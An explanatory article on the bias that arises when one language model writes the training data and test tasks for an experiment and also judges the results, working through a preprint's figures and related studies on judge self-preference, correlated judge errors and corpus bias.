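# Generator-Judge Overlap: Bias When One Model Writes the Training Data, the Tests and the Verdicts

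## One model in four jobs, and the study that raised the problem

Generator-judge overlap occurs when the same language model, or a close relative of it, writes the material for an AI experiment and also grades the outcome. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in response to text. They can write exam questions, sample answers and marks very cheaply, and researchers sometimes let one model do all of it. The score from such an experiment is hard to interpret because it may mean that the tested system is good at the task, or that the system has come to resemble the model that set and marked it.

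Models write some of the text used in training. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. People can write those examples, but a strong model writes them faster. Researchers call its output synthetic data, and using it is common. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the training mix included "synthetic data generated by other models". Research projects tend to be smaller. A large model writes hundreds or thousands of worked solutions, known as traces, and a small model, the student, learns from them.

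Traces then have to be selected for the training set, and the student's answers later have to be checked for correctness. A short script can check a number or a "yes", but prose needs a reader, which is now often another language model, called a judge, that follows written grading instructions. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe filtering by such judges as common practice. They point out that under the usual instructions, the judge assesses whether an answer is helpful and truthful but doesn't check it against the passage it came from.

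The generator is the model that writes any part of the material. The corpus is everything it writes before the judging starts, including test tasks and training traces. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry, such as Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen models. Models in the same family may share preferences and blind spots, so a judge from the generator's family counts as overlap even when the two models have different names.

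### Forty skills and one model

The running example here is *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, a May 2026 preprint by Igor Strozzi, who worked alone at the applied mathematics department of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, described above.) Strozzi (2026) asked what small models learn when they are trained on examples of a large model following explicit step-by-step methods. They might learn to use such methods when a prompt contains them, or they might only learn to imitate the look of the answers.

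The raw material was a list of 40 skills that Strozzi curated by hand, such as spotting a false dilemma, noticing base-rate neglect, drawing a transitive inference or reading a metaphor. From there Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, took over four jobs:

1. It rewrote each skill as a procedure, with ordered steps, criteria for when to use the skill, constraints, and a positive and a negative worked example.
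2. It wrote 15 tasks for each skill, 600 in all, knowing in each case which skill the task should exercise. Of these, 400 went to training and 200 to testing.
3. It solved the training tasks with the matching procedure in its prompt, which produced the traces.
4. It judged answers as passing or failing.

Opus did the fourth job, judging, twice. It first judged its own traces, and this determined what the students learned from, because the 353 traces that passed became the training set. Later it graded the students' answers to the test tasks.

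The students were three Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Strozzi fine-tuned each of them on the 353 traces, then tested each on the 200 test tasks twice, once with the matching procedure in the prompt and once without it. Strozzi also ran the same test on the three models without fine-tuning and, as a reference point, on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

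Opus was originally meant to grade only the 33 free-form tasks out of 200. Most of the test consists of yes/no questions, single-word answers and rankings, and for the other 167 tasks a script looked for a closing line that began with "ANSWER:". The untrained 4B model scored 0 out of 200 under this system, but spot checks showed it reaching correct answers and then failing to write the line. Strozzi therefore sent every answer to Opus, and the headline results are based on those verdicts. This was a reasonable fix, and all the scores that could be compared went up. But it also increased the overlap, because Opus now graded six times as many test tasks, all of which it had written.

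### The procedure effect and the lift

Two differences carry the results. The procedure effect, written Δ, compares the same model under two prompts:

Δ = pass rate with the procedure − pass rate without it

The lift compares the procedure effect across training:

lift = Δ after fine-tuning − Δ before fine-tuning

For the smallest student before training, the pass rate was 0.590 with the procedure and 0.665 without it, so Δ = 0.590 − 0.665 = −0.075. After training the rates were 0.705 and 0.710, so Δ = −0.005. The lift is −0.005 − (−0.075) = +0.070. The other two students work out in the same way:

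| Student | Before: without | Before: with | Δ before | After: without | After: with | Δ after | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.665 | 0.590 | −0.075 | 0.710 | 0.705 | −0.005 | +0.070 |
| 2B | 0.755 | 0.815 | +0.060 | 0.815 | 0.915 | +0.100 | +0.040 |
| 4B | 0.850 | 0.840 | −0.010 | 0.920 | 0.985 | +0.065 | +0.075 |

Each of the 200 tasks is worth 0.005, so before training, the 0.8B model passed 15 fewer tasks with the procedure than without it, the 2B model 12 more and the 4B model 2 fewer. Strozzi suggests that the smallest model makes errors at each step and cannot recover from them, while the 4B model can already solve most tasks directly and the steps only hinder it. A difference of two tasks is weak evidence for the explanation about the 4B model. After training, the 4B student with the procedure passed 197 of the 200 tasks, as many as Haiku, but the student had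 trained on tasks constructed this way and Haiku had not.

The lift also equals the gain in the "with" column minus the gain in the "without" column, which for the 4B student is 0.145 − 0.070 = 0.075. This difference of differences removes anything that fine-tuning improves equally under both prompts, such as the habit of ending with a clear answer. Strozzi reads the remainder as evidence that the students learned to use the procedure as well as what an answer looks like.

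A procedure effect can also grow because a model gets worse without the procedure. This happened in one side experiment, where Strozzi retrained whole layers of the 0.8B model. Under the original, mostly script-based scoring, Δ was a large +0.150, but the pass rate without the procedure had fallen from 0.625 to 0.465. The student had begun to refer to a block of instructions that was not in its prompt. Strozzi rightly set the number aside as an artefact. In the three main runs both pass rates rose, so their lifts do not have this problem.

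Strozzi made a single run of each configuration, with one random seed, and the lifts amount to only 14, 8 and 15 tasks. The preprint gives 95% confidence intervals for the procedure effects after training at 2B (+0.040 to +0.160) and 4B (+0.030 to +0.105), but none for the lifts. A lift is the effect after training minus the effect before it, so it includes the error in both estimates. If the 2B model's two effects were about equally uncertain and their errors were independent, the standard error of its lift is roughly 0.04, as large as the lift itself. Strozzi argues that comparisons of lifts between sizes avoid the sampling noise because each lift has its own baseline. This looks mistaken to the extent that another baseline adds noise. The description of the lift as "roughly uniform" across sizes may be true, but the data would look much the same if the 2B student had gained nothing.

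In an earlier version of the work, Strozzi measured the untrained 0.8B model through different software and found a procedure effect of +0.055. On matched software, with the same scoring, the effect was −0.115, and Strozzi withdrew the conclusion based on the first figure. The study also has no control student trained on 353 ordinary Opus answers without procedures, so its results don't show whether the procedures produced the lift or whether any Opus traces would have.

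In the preprint, Strozzi ranks the overlap as the strongest methodological threat in the experiment. As a check, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 regraded the stored answers from all seven tested configurations, and no finding changed direction. This check addresses only judging, one of the model's four jobs. Strozzi writes that the overlap in generating the corpus is "structurally unbounded by judging-stage cross-validation".

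The claim is only that regrading cannot put an upper limit on bias from the Opus-written corpus, because the second judge reads answers to the same tasks from the same students. It does not imply that the corpus is biased, or that any bias is large enough to matter. Strozzi does guess, however, that the remaining bias is most likely to be in the corpus.

### The same arrangement elsewhere

Few pipelines are as concentrated as this one. Other researchers combine some of the jobs and separate others, and it matters which.

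Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Lexsi Labs, studied how best to filter synthetic question-and-answer pairs. Qwen3 models of three sizes wrote the pairs from passages of commercial contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. Larger Qwen3 models judged the pairs, and the student was also a Qwen3 model. The team lists this reliance on one family as a limitation and asks for replication across families. Some parts of the design did not depend on Qwen3. The source passages were not synthetic, the team planted known faults in about a fifth of the samples to count how many the judges caught, and it scored the final students with text-similarity measures instead of a model judge. A bias shared across the Qwen3 family could still have affected which samples passed the filter.

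The pipeline in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) is closer to Strozzi's. The paper is about AI agents that delegate parts of a job to other agents and must decide which files and tools each helper may use. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, wrote tasks and procedures and then carried them out, producing 4,413 recorded runs. A judge kept 2,871 of them for training. The paper calls this judge independent, and it did not see the procedures, but it was also GLM-5.2. It marked down 385 runs for not looking natural. When a model applies that criterion to its own work, its verdicts depend to some extent on its own habits.

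When the team trained the student, a Qwen3.5 model, on unfiltered runs instead of filtered ones, its task completion on an outside benchmark fell from 56.6% to 49.2%. The precision with which it granted file access fell from 59.5% to 30.5%, below the untrained model's 35.4%. To test how much the choice of judge mattered, the team had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol regrade 100 randomly chosen runs, and the two judges agreed on 91. If that sample is typical, they would disagree on about 400 runs in the full set. *From Procedures to Permissions* has one protection that Strozzi's design lacks, because its test tasks come from benchmarks that other groups built, not from GLM-5.2.

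Some researchers separate the roles on purpose. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared memory systems for AI assistants on the simulated histories of fictional users. A program that used no language model generated the facts of each user's life, and the questions and correct answers came from those facts. Amazon's Nova Pro wrote the chats and emails containing the facts, but it neither set the correct answers nor graded any responses. Spencer chose it because it belongs to a different family from the answering model (Claude Haiku 4.5) and the judge (Claude Sonnet 5). Those two share a family, so Spencer had DeepSeek v3.2, which is outside it, regrade the answers.

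Overlap also occurs in safety testing, where the score is meant to show whether a model behaves badly. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), released on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, is a tool that builds such tests automatically. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions. One model then interprets the description, invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, and plays the user and the surrounding software while the tested model responds. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share scoring 7 or more. In the published comparison of 16 models, which included Claude models, Claude Opus 4.1 filled every role except that of the tested model.

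Gupta and colleagues checked the judge against 40 conversations that they had labelled by hand, and its scores correlated with theirs at 0.86, the highest of any judge they tried. They also asked different models to write politically themed test questions. GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, while Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. In a second comparison, they kept the scenarios and the Opus judge fixed and changed only the model that ran the conversations, which was enough to change the safety score substantially. The target was a model with secret instructions to become increasingly peppy. With most models running the conversations, its score differed from a normal model's by about 6 points, but with GPT-5 the difference was 1 point.

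These tools inform decisions about real products. Petri, a companion tool, has one model simulate scenarios and another score the transcripts. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute also uses it. Anthropic has since built Bloom into Petri and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. Whoever runs a test still chooses which model writes the scenarios and which one grades them, and Bloom already lets users pick a different model for each stage.

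## Bias in the verdicts, and what a judge from another family can bound

Judging is the easiest of the four jobs to repeat, because a second model can grade the existing answers for a few dollars. How much this helps depends on how biased the first judge is and whether the second judge has the same bias.

### How much self-preference is undeserved

A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Much of the early evidence came from news summaries. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. That year, Rickard Stureborg and colleagues also found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words the judge would have predicted. This suggested that a judge could favour its own output without recognising it,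 because a model writes by choosing likely words and its output nearly always has low perplexity for it. The same may be true of text from related models or from students trained on its traces, a problem known as preference leakage, which a later section covers.

Neither finding shows whether the favoured text was better. A model that writes better summaries than its rivals should prefer its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used tasks with checkable answers, namely mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and short programs. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The comparisons were informative when exactly one of the two answers was correct.

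When the largest Qwen model preferred its own mathematics answer in such a case, it was right about 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong in these cases. Suppose it is right in 95 of 100 and always chooses its own answer in those. At the 86% rate, it also chooses its own answer in about four of the other five, so it is right roughly 96% of the times it prefers its own answer. Chen and colleagues call a model's preference for its own wrong answer harmful self-preference, and found that stronger models were generally more prone to it when they erred.

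It isn't clear that the "self" matters in those cases, though. A model that has got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and might vote for the same sort of mistake from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior, replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model, and kept the opposing answer the same. Only the difference between the two votes counts as self-preference:

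self-preference = P(vote for own bad answer) − P(vote for another model's bad answer)

The team reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the self-preference originally measured exceeded the control. For the largest Qwen model on mathematics, measured self-preference fell from 54.1% to 20.0%, though that result rests on just 20 questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 32.9% to −4.7%. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior news summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. About half the results lost statistical significance, but larger Qwen models still showed a clear self-preference on several tasks.

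This control probably removes too much here, because the replacement answer could come from any model that had failed in the same way, including another model from the judge's family. If a judge favours its whole family, the subtraction cancels some of that bias.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measured family bias separately. Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded one another's answers, and three trained people also rated each answer. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated (helpfulness, conciseness and so on), their regression is:

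judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a relative wrote it)

Here γ is the extra credit a judge gives its own answers after accounting for the human rating, and λ is the extra credit it gives its relatives' answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges favoured their relatives' answers. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The effects were small, but average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1, so a bias of about 0.02 was comparable to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human ratings were noisy, which could make real differences in quality look like bias, but the pattern persisted when models from a left-out family replaced the human raters.

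On this evidence, some strong models do show self-preference, but much less than the raw figures suggested. Strozzi's lifts are only 4 to 7.5 percentage points, so a few points of bias would still matter.

### When a biased judge would distort the lift

In the test, Claude Opus 4.7 graded only answers from the Qwen students and from Haiku, another Claude model, and none of its own writing. If it were equally lenient towards every answer from a given student, the leniency would cancel out of the procedure effect.

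The extra credit that Opus gives to answers written with the procedure distorts the lift only if it changes with training. This could happen because a student trained on Opus traces and then given an Opus procedure in its prompt may write in the most Opus-like style of all. A judge from another family should favor that style less, so if this kind of bias were large, the lifts would probably shrink under such a judge.

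### GPT-5.4 grades the same answers

Strozzi's check with GPT-5.4 covered 2,800 answers, 400 from each configuration. The shift in the last column is the procedure effect under GPT-5.4 minus the effect under Opus.

| Model | GPT-5.4: without | GPT-5.4: with | Δ, GPT-5.4 | Δ, Opus | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B before | 0.670 | 0.585 | −0.085 | −0.075 | −0.010 |
| 0.8B after | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.000 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
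| 2B before | 0.750 | 0.835 | +0.085 | +0.060 | +0.025 |
| 2B after | 0.815 | 0.915 | +0.100 | +0.100 | 0.000 |
| 4B before | 0.850 | 0.805 | −0.045 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| 4B after | 0.920 | 0.980 | +0.060 | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.955 | 0.975 | +0.020 | +0.030 | −0.010 |

The preprint mistakenly gives the largest shift as "0.035 pp" (percentage points). The shift is 0.035 as a proportion, which is 3.5 percentage points, or seven tasks out of 200.

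The two judges gave the same verdict on between 93.25% and 100% of the answers, depending on the configuration. Raw agreement like this flatters judges when most answers pass, since two judges who passed answers at random would also agree much of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For the untrained 4B model, Opus passed 84.5% of all answers and GPT-5.4 passed 82.75%. By chance they would both pass an answer 69.9% of the time and both fail it 2.7% of the time, so chance agreement is 72.6%. Their observed agreement was 93.25%, so kappa is (0.9325 − 0.726) / (1 − 0.726), or about 0.754. Kappa values in the study range from this to 1.000.

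The highest value is for the trained 2B student, where the judges gave identical verdicts on all 400 answers, including 54 failures. This is a little surprising, because the same judges differed on 1.5% of the answers from the untrained 0.8B model. It may be chance, but it is worth checking in the logs that Strozzi released.

The lifts, which carry the argument of the preprint, moved more than these agreement figures might suggest:

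| Student | Lift, Opus | Lift, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | +0.070 (14 tasks) | +0.085 (17 tasks) |
| 2B | +0.040 (8 tasks) | +0.015 (3 tasks) |
| 4B | +0.075 (15 tasks) | +0.105 (21 tasks) |

All three lifts stay positive, as Strozzi reports, but the 2B lift falls by more than half. The verdicts after training were identical. GPT-5.4 gave the untrained 2B model four more passes with the procedure and one fewer without it, and those five tasks account for the whole drop. "Roughly uniform" also describes the lifts less well, because the gap between the smallest and the largest grows from 3.5 points to 9.

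GPT-5.4 found larger lifts than Opus did at two of the three sizes. This gives the original result some support, because GPT-5.4 should have found smaller lifts if Opus had been rewarding its own style in the trained students. Opus also didn't favour Haiku by much. It passed Haiku on two more tasks than GPT-5.4 did with the procedure, and on the same number without it. But Haiku passes nearly every task, so this comparison could not have revealed much favouritism.

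Strozzi presents each pair of lifts as a range, such as +0.015 to +0.040 for the 2B model, and calls the ranges bounds. But the ends of each range are the lifts from two judges grading the same answers, and a third judge could give a lift outside it. The regrading shows how much the result depends on using Opus instead of GPT-5.4, which is at most 3 points for the lifts. It doesn't measure any bias the two judges share.

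### Changing the kind of judge

Replacing the answer-line script with Opus had already moved the procedure effects by as much as replacing Opus with GPT-5.4 did, or slightly more. Pass rates rose under both prompts, but they rose more with the procedure:

| Model | Rise without | Rise with | Change in Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B after | +0.075 | +0.120 | +0.045 |
| 2B after | +0.065 | +0.090 | +0.025 |
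| 4B after | +0.085 | +0.105 | +0.020 |
| Haiku 4.5 | +0.170 | +0.185 | +0.015 |

Strozzi attributes this to how the answers end. A student that works through a procedure sometimes states its conclusion within the narration, where the script can't find it, so the script penalized answers written with the procedure more than others. The change in scoring also lowers the p-value for the trained 4B student's procedure effect from 0.049, which is barely significant, to about 0.001.

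The explanation is plausible, but the numbers would look the same if Opus were too lenient toward answers that follow a procedure. GPT-5.4's similar verdicts are evidence against a bias specific to Opus, but both models could be too lenient in the same way, for example by crediting an answer with a conclusion it never quite states.

The lifts changed less between the two scorings than the procedure effects did. The 0.8B model's lift was +0.065 under the original scoring and +0.070 under Opus, and the 2B model's was +0.050 and +0.040. The script had penalised the procedure both before and after training, so most of the penalty cancelled out in the lift. The 4B model's lift can't be compared this way because the script had given it zero before training.

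### What a low kappa does and doesn't mean

Kappa depends on how often each verdict occurs. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to write fallacious arguments and had two other models label nearly 24,000 responses. One label applied to about 5% of them. The judges agreed on whether it applied 94.7% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.45, because two judges who each applied the label at random to 5% of responses would agree about 90% of the time.

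*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a much lower kappa, but its main finding still held. The study used language models to write English exam questions for schools, and a commercial model-based evaluator accepted 97.8% of the 9,074 questions in the final run. The main finding was that models write multiple-choice questions well but struggle with fill-in-the-blank questions, whose answer key has to list every acceptable word.

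The team then had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B regrade 390 questions without seeing the first verdicts. In the main sample of 100 questions per format, the commercial evaluator's acceptance rate had been 2 points lower for fill-in-the-blank questions than for multiple-choice ones. The gap was 28.7 points with Gemini and 10 points with GPT-5.1. With Qwen3, which accepted almost everything, it was 1 point and could easily be chance.

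On individual questions, however, the new judges often disagreed with the old one. Kappa was between 0.33 and 0.43 in the full sample, where the team had included extra failures, and about 0.13 after they reweighted the sample to match the real failure rate. The new judges didn't agree with one another any better. Chen, Lin and colleagues conclude that the 97.8% is a pass rate under one particular evaluator, not a defect rate.

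A comparison between groups can hold even when judges disagree about many single items, if the disagreement doesn't favour the same group as the original finding. By contrast, the judges of Strozzi's 2B result agreed on at least 93% of answers in every configuration, but the lift was only eight tasks, and five tasks were enough to remove most of it. For a small effect, recomputing the effect under each judge is more useful than reporting kappa.

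### How much a third judge adds

Strozzi suggests adding a judge from a third family, such as Gemini or Llama, at an estimated cost of $5 to $10 for a sample of 200 answers. How much information this would buy depends on whether the new judge makes its own mistakes or repeats those of the other two. A formula from survey statistics converts a panel of judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

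n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, the judges err independently and the panel is worth k judges. If φ is 1, they all err on the same items and a panel of any size is worth only one judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a model made an error when it disagreed with their majority. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

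At that correlation, two judges are worth 2 / 1.391 = 1.44 votes and three are worth 3 / 1.782 = 1.68. Adding more judges would never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Pairs of models from different families were only slightly less correlated than pairs from the same family, averaging about 0.39 against 0.44. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest (0.60), followed by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59). If Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also had a correlation of 0.59, their two votes would count as 1.26 independent votes. They are newer models doing a different task, so this is only a rough guide.

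Crowd mistakes and ambiguous sentences may explain some of these shared "errors", but they can't explain all of them. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On a separate test, where models chose the better of two responses, they were worth 1.99.

People did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. The comparison somewhat favors them, because Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's overall tally, so the result doesn't reflect any habits that particular annotators shared. The standard of correctness was also the majority view of the same crowd. Still, their roughly two-to-one advantage suggests that people would add something that another model doesn't. A later section considers how to use their labels as a correction.

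Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) repeated the exercise in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* with more recent judges, which had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were worth 1.41 independent votes. Two judges with the same correlation would be worth 1.28, so the third adds only about an eighth of a vote.

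The effective number of votes describes how much independent information a panel contains. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be. They also show that extra verdicts can make a result look more certain than it is. In one experiment they repeatedly compared two sets of responses on samples of 100 items, with ten judges voting on each item. In 28% of the samples, the difference was statistically significant when each vote was counted as a separate observation but not when each item was. Adding a third judge to Strozzi's experiment would likewise add verdicts but leave the number of test tasks at 200, so it wouldn't reduce the sampling error in the lifts.

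Agreement also does not show that the judges are right. In Kohli's main dataset, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kanke likewise treats agreement between two model judges as evidence only that they are consistent, and treats the more subtle labels as provisional until people have checked them.

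The strongest available model may not be the best third judge for finding errors that Opus and GPT-5.4 share. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading commercial models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five open-weight judges to six commercial ones raised the panel from 1.88 effective votes to 3.83. But the open-weight judges made many more mistakes, and on that dataset the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Of Strozzi's two suggestions, Llama might therefore reveal more shared errors than Gemini, but someone would have to check whether Llama was right when it disagreed with the other judges.

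## Why changing the judge cannot detect bias in the corpus

A measured procedure effect depends on who wrote the procedures, the test tasks and the training traces, as well as on who graded the answers. One can write it as

Δ(P, T, S; J)

where P is the author of the procedures, T the author of the tasks, S the author of the traces (the worked solutions) and J the judge. For the trained 4B student, Strozzi measured Δ(Opus, Opus, Opus; Opus) = 0.065. The regrading gave Δ(Opus, Opus, Opus; GPT-5.4) = 0.060. Only the last entry changed.

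### Splitting the error

Let Δ* stand for the effect that a researcher would like to know: how much a procedure helps on tasks that nobody wrote to suit it, when the student's training did not resemble the test and the judge makes no mistakes. The total error then splits into two parts:

Δ(P, T, S; J) − Δ* = [Δ(P, T, S; J) − Δ(P, T, S; perfect judge)] + [Δ(P, T, S; perfect judge) − Δ*]

The first bracket is the judge error and the second is the corpus error. Comparing two judges means subtracting one measured effect from another. Both effects contain the same corpus error, so it disappears:

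0.065 − 0.060 = Opus's judge error − GPT-5.4's judge error

If GPT-5.4 graded almost perfectly, the difference of 0.005 would be a good estimate of Opus's judge error. It would not measure the corpus error, which cancels out whatever its size, even in a comparison between ten judges.

The problem is a general one in measurement. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out a formula for the error in comparing systems on a benchmark that model judges score:

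error variance = σ²(system × item) / number of items + σ²(system × judge) / number of judges + terms that shrink as either number grows

The first σ² measures how much the systems' relative scores vary across items, and the second how much they vary across judges. Anand's main point is that adding items does not change the judge term. By the same formula, adding judges likewise leaves the item term unchanged. The formula could include a term for the author of the items, divided by the number of authors, but one author wrote all the items in Strozzi's study, so there is no variation from which to estimate that term.

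In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) reports a standard reliability coefficient of 0.522 for verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5, nearly 5% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. With a single judge, the judge's errors mix with the other sources of variation, and no later calculation can separate them. Zhu discusses a fixed judge, but the same reasoning applies to a fixed author of the corpus.

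### Two worlds with identical verdicts

The two worlds below are invented, but both fit the data for the trained 4B student. With Opus as the judge, the student passed 184 of the 200 tasks without the procedure and 197 with it. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it passed 184 without the procedure and 196 with it.

In World A, Opus wrote much the same tasks for the 40 skills as any careful teacher would have. The corpus does not inflate the procedure's measured gain, which really is 13 tasks in 200.

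In World B, Opus tended to make tasks difficult at exactly the points its own procedure had a step to handle. This accounts for 12 of the 13 extra passes. On tasks written by someone else, the procedure would produce one extra pass in 200.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True effect, Δ* | 0.065 | 0.005 |
| Added by the corpus | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Measured with Opus as judge | 0.065 | 0.065 |
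| Measured with GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.060 | 0.060 |

The student's answers are identical in both worlds, so any judge would return the same verdicts in both, and every agreement statistic would match. A better judge wouldn't help, because the 12 answers in World B are correct and should pass.

Economists call such cases observationally equivalent. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) distinguishes between what can be learned from unlimited data of the same kind and how precisely it can be learned from a finite sample. If Opus wrote 20,000 more tasks in the same way, we could estimate the 0.065 figure very precisely, but we would be no closer to knowing which world we were in.

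The confidence interval for this effect has the same limitation. Strozzi obtained it by repeatedly resampling the 200 tasks, so it accounts for chance variation in which tasks Opus wrote, but not for Opus having written all of them. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces a version of this mistake, long known in psychology, to a 1973 paper by Clark, who named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers commit it when they test a particular set of words or sentences and then make claims about language in general. Resampling the tasks guards against generalizing from particular tasks, but not against generalizing from a single author.

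### What "unbounded" means

A pass rate lies between 0 and 1, so any procedure effect lies between −1 and 1. Without further assumptions, this is the only limit on Δ*. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such limits a priori bounds. In an ordinary comparison of two treatments, researchers see each participant's outcome under one of the two treatments, which cuts the width of the range from 2 to 1. Strozzi's data don't narrow the range for Δ* even that much, because Strozzi never compared results with and without a procedure on tasks by another author.

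If Opus's grading was perfect, the corpus error is 0.065 − Δ*, which could range from −0.935 to 1.065. The extremes are implausible, but only for reasons that come from outside the data. Molinari recommends starting with the range that the data alone allow and then showing how far each assumption narrows it. If we assume that the procedure does not harm the trained student and that Opus's authorship did not hide any of the benefit, Δ* lies between 0 and 0.065. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the second could well be false, because easy tasks can hide a benefit.

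A bias that no one has bounded may still be tiny. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) studied a training set of multiple-choice questions in which the right option came from a real document and a model had written the wrong ones. A model trained on these questions could learn to spot machine-written text instead of solving the problem. Xin trained one small Qwen3 model on the original questions and another on a version in which every option had been rewritten in the same way, which removed the clue. If the first model had learned to use the clue, putting an original machine-written option back among the wrong answers should have hurt it more than the second. But its accuracy fell by 2.1 points, while the second model's fell by 2.7.

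This is only weak evidence that the clue was harmless, because the models had barely learned the task and so had little chance to learn a shortcut. Training lasted just 60 steps, and both models scored between 19% and 23% on these tests, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

In other studies, the results depended a good deal on which model wrote the material. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on catching flawed answers. All seven scored lower, by 17.8 points on average, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answers instead of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had rated the two sets of flaws as equally subtle. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether transcripts from each of the six came from a test or from real use, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Researchers who had material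 from only one model could not detect such an effect, however many judges they used.

### Which corpus biases cancel

The procedure effect is a difference between two pass rates, so a bias in the corpus matters only if it moves one rate more than the other.

If Opus's tasks are too easy both with and without the procedure, the measured effect of the procedure usually changes little. Suppose a student passes 70% of fair tasks without the procedure and 85% with it. If Opus's tasks are easier by 10 points, the rates become 80% and 95%, and the effect is still 15 points. If they are easier by 25 points, the first rate rises to 95%, but the second can't exceed 100%, so the effect shrinks to 5 points.

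The trained 4B student is close to this ceiling. It failed only 16 tasks without the procedure, so the procedure could have added at most 16 passes, and it added 13. For 29 of the 40 skills, the student already passed all five test tasks without the procedure, so the procedure could only lower those scores or leave them unchanged. The easy tasks have probably made the effect look smaller than it would on a harder test, whereas the concern about overlap is that it would make the effect look larger.

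Bias from building tasks around the procedure doesn't cancel out. Opus wrote each task to exercise a particular skill, and the prompt later contained the procedure for that skill. Strozzi mentions that many tasks include "constructed traps for procedure-skipping models". Such a trap causes more failures when a student lacks the procedure than when it has it, and the whole difference goes into Δ.

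Whether this counts as bias depends on the claim. Strozzi claims only that trained students apply a procedure better when the task and the procedure match, and for that claim a close match is part of the design. The match becomes a bias if a reader concludes that procedures help this much in ordinary work, where nobody has chosen the right procedure in advance or planted the difficulty it addresses.

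For the lift, what matters is how much the bias in the procedure effect changes with training:

bias in lift = bias in Δ after training − bias in Δ before training

The match between tasks and procedures cancels out of the lift only if it adds the same amount, say 0.03, to both effects, and it may not. The untrained 0.8B model did worse with the procedures than without them, so it probably gained little from tasks where following the steps raises the score. If training taught it to follow the steps, it would start to gain from those tasks, and part of the lift would come from how Opus built them.

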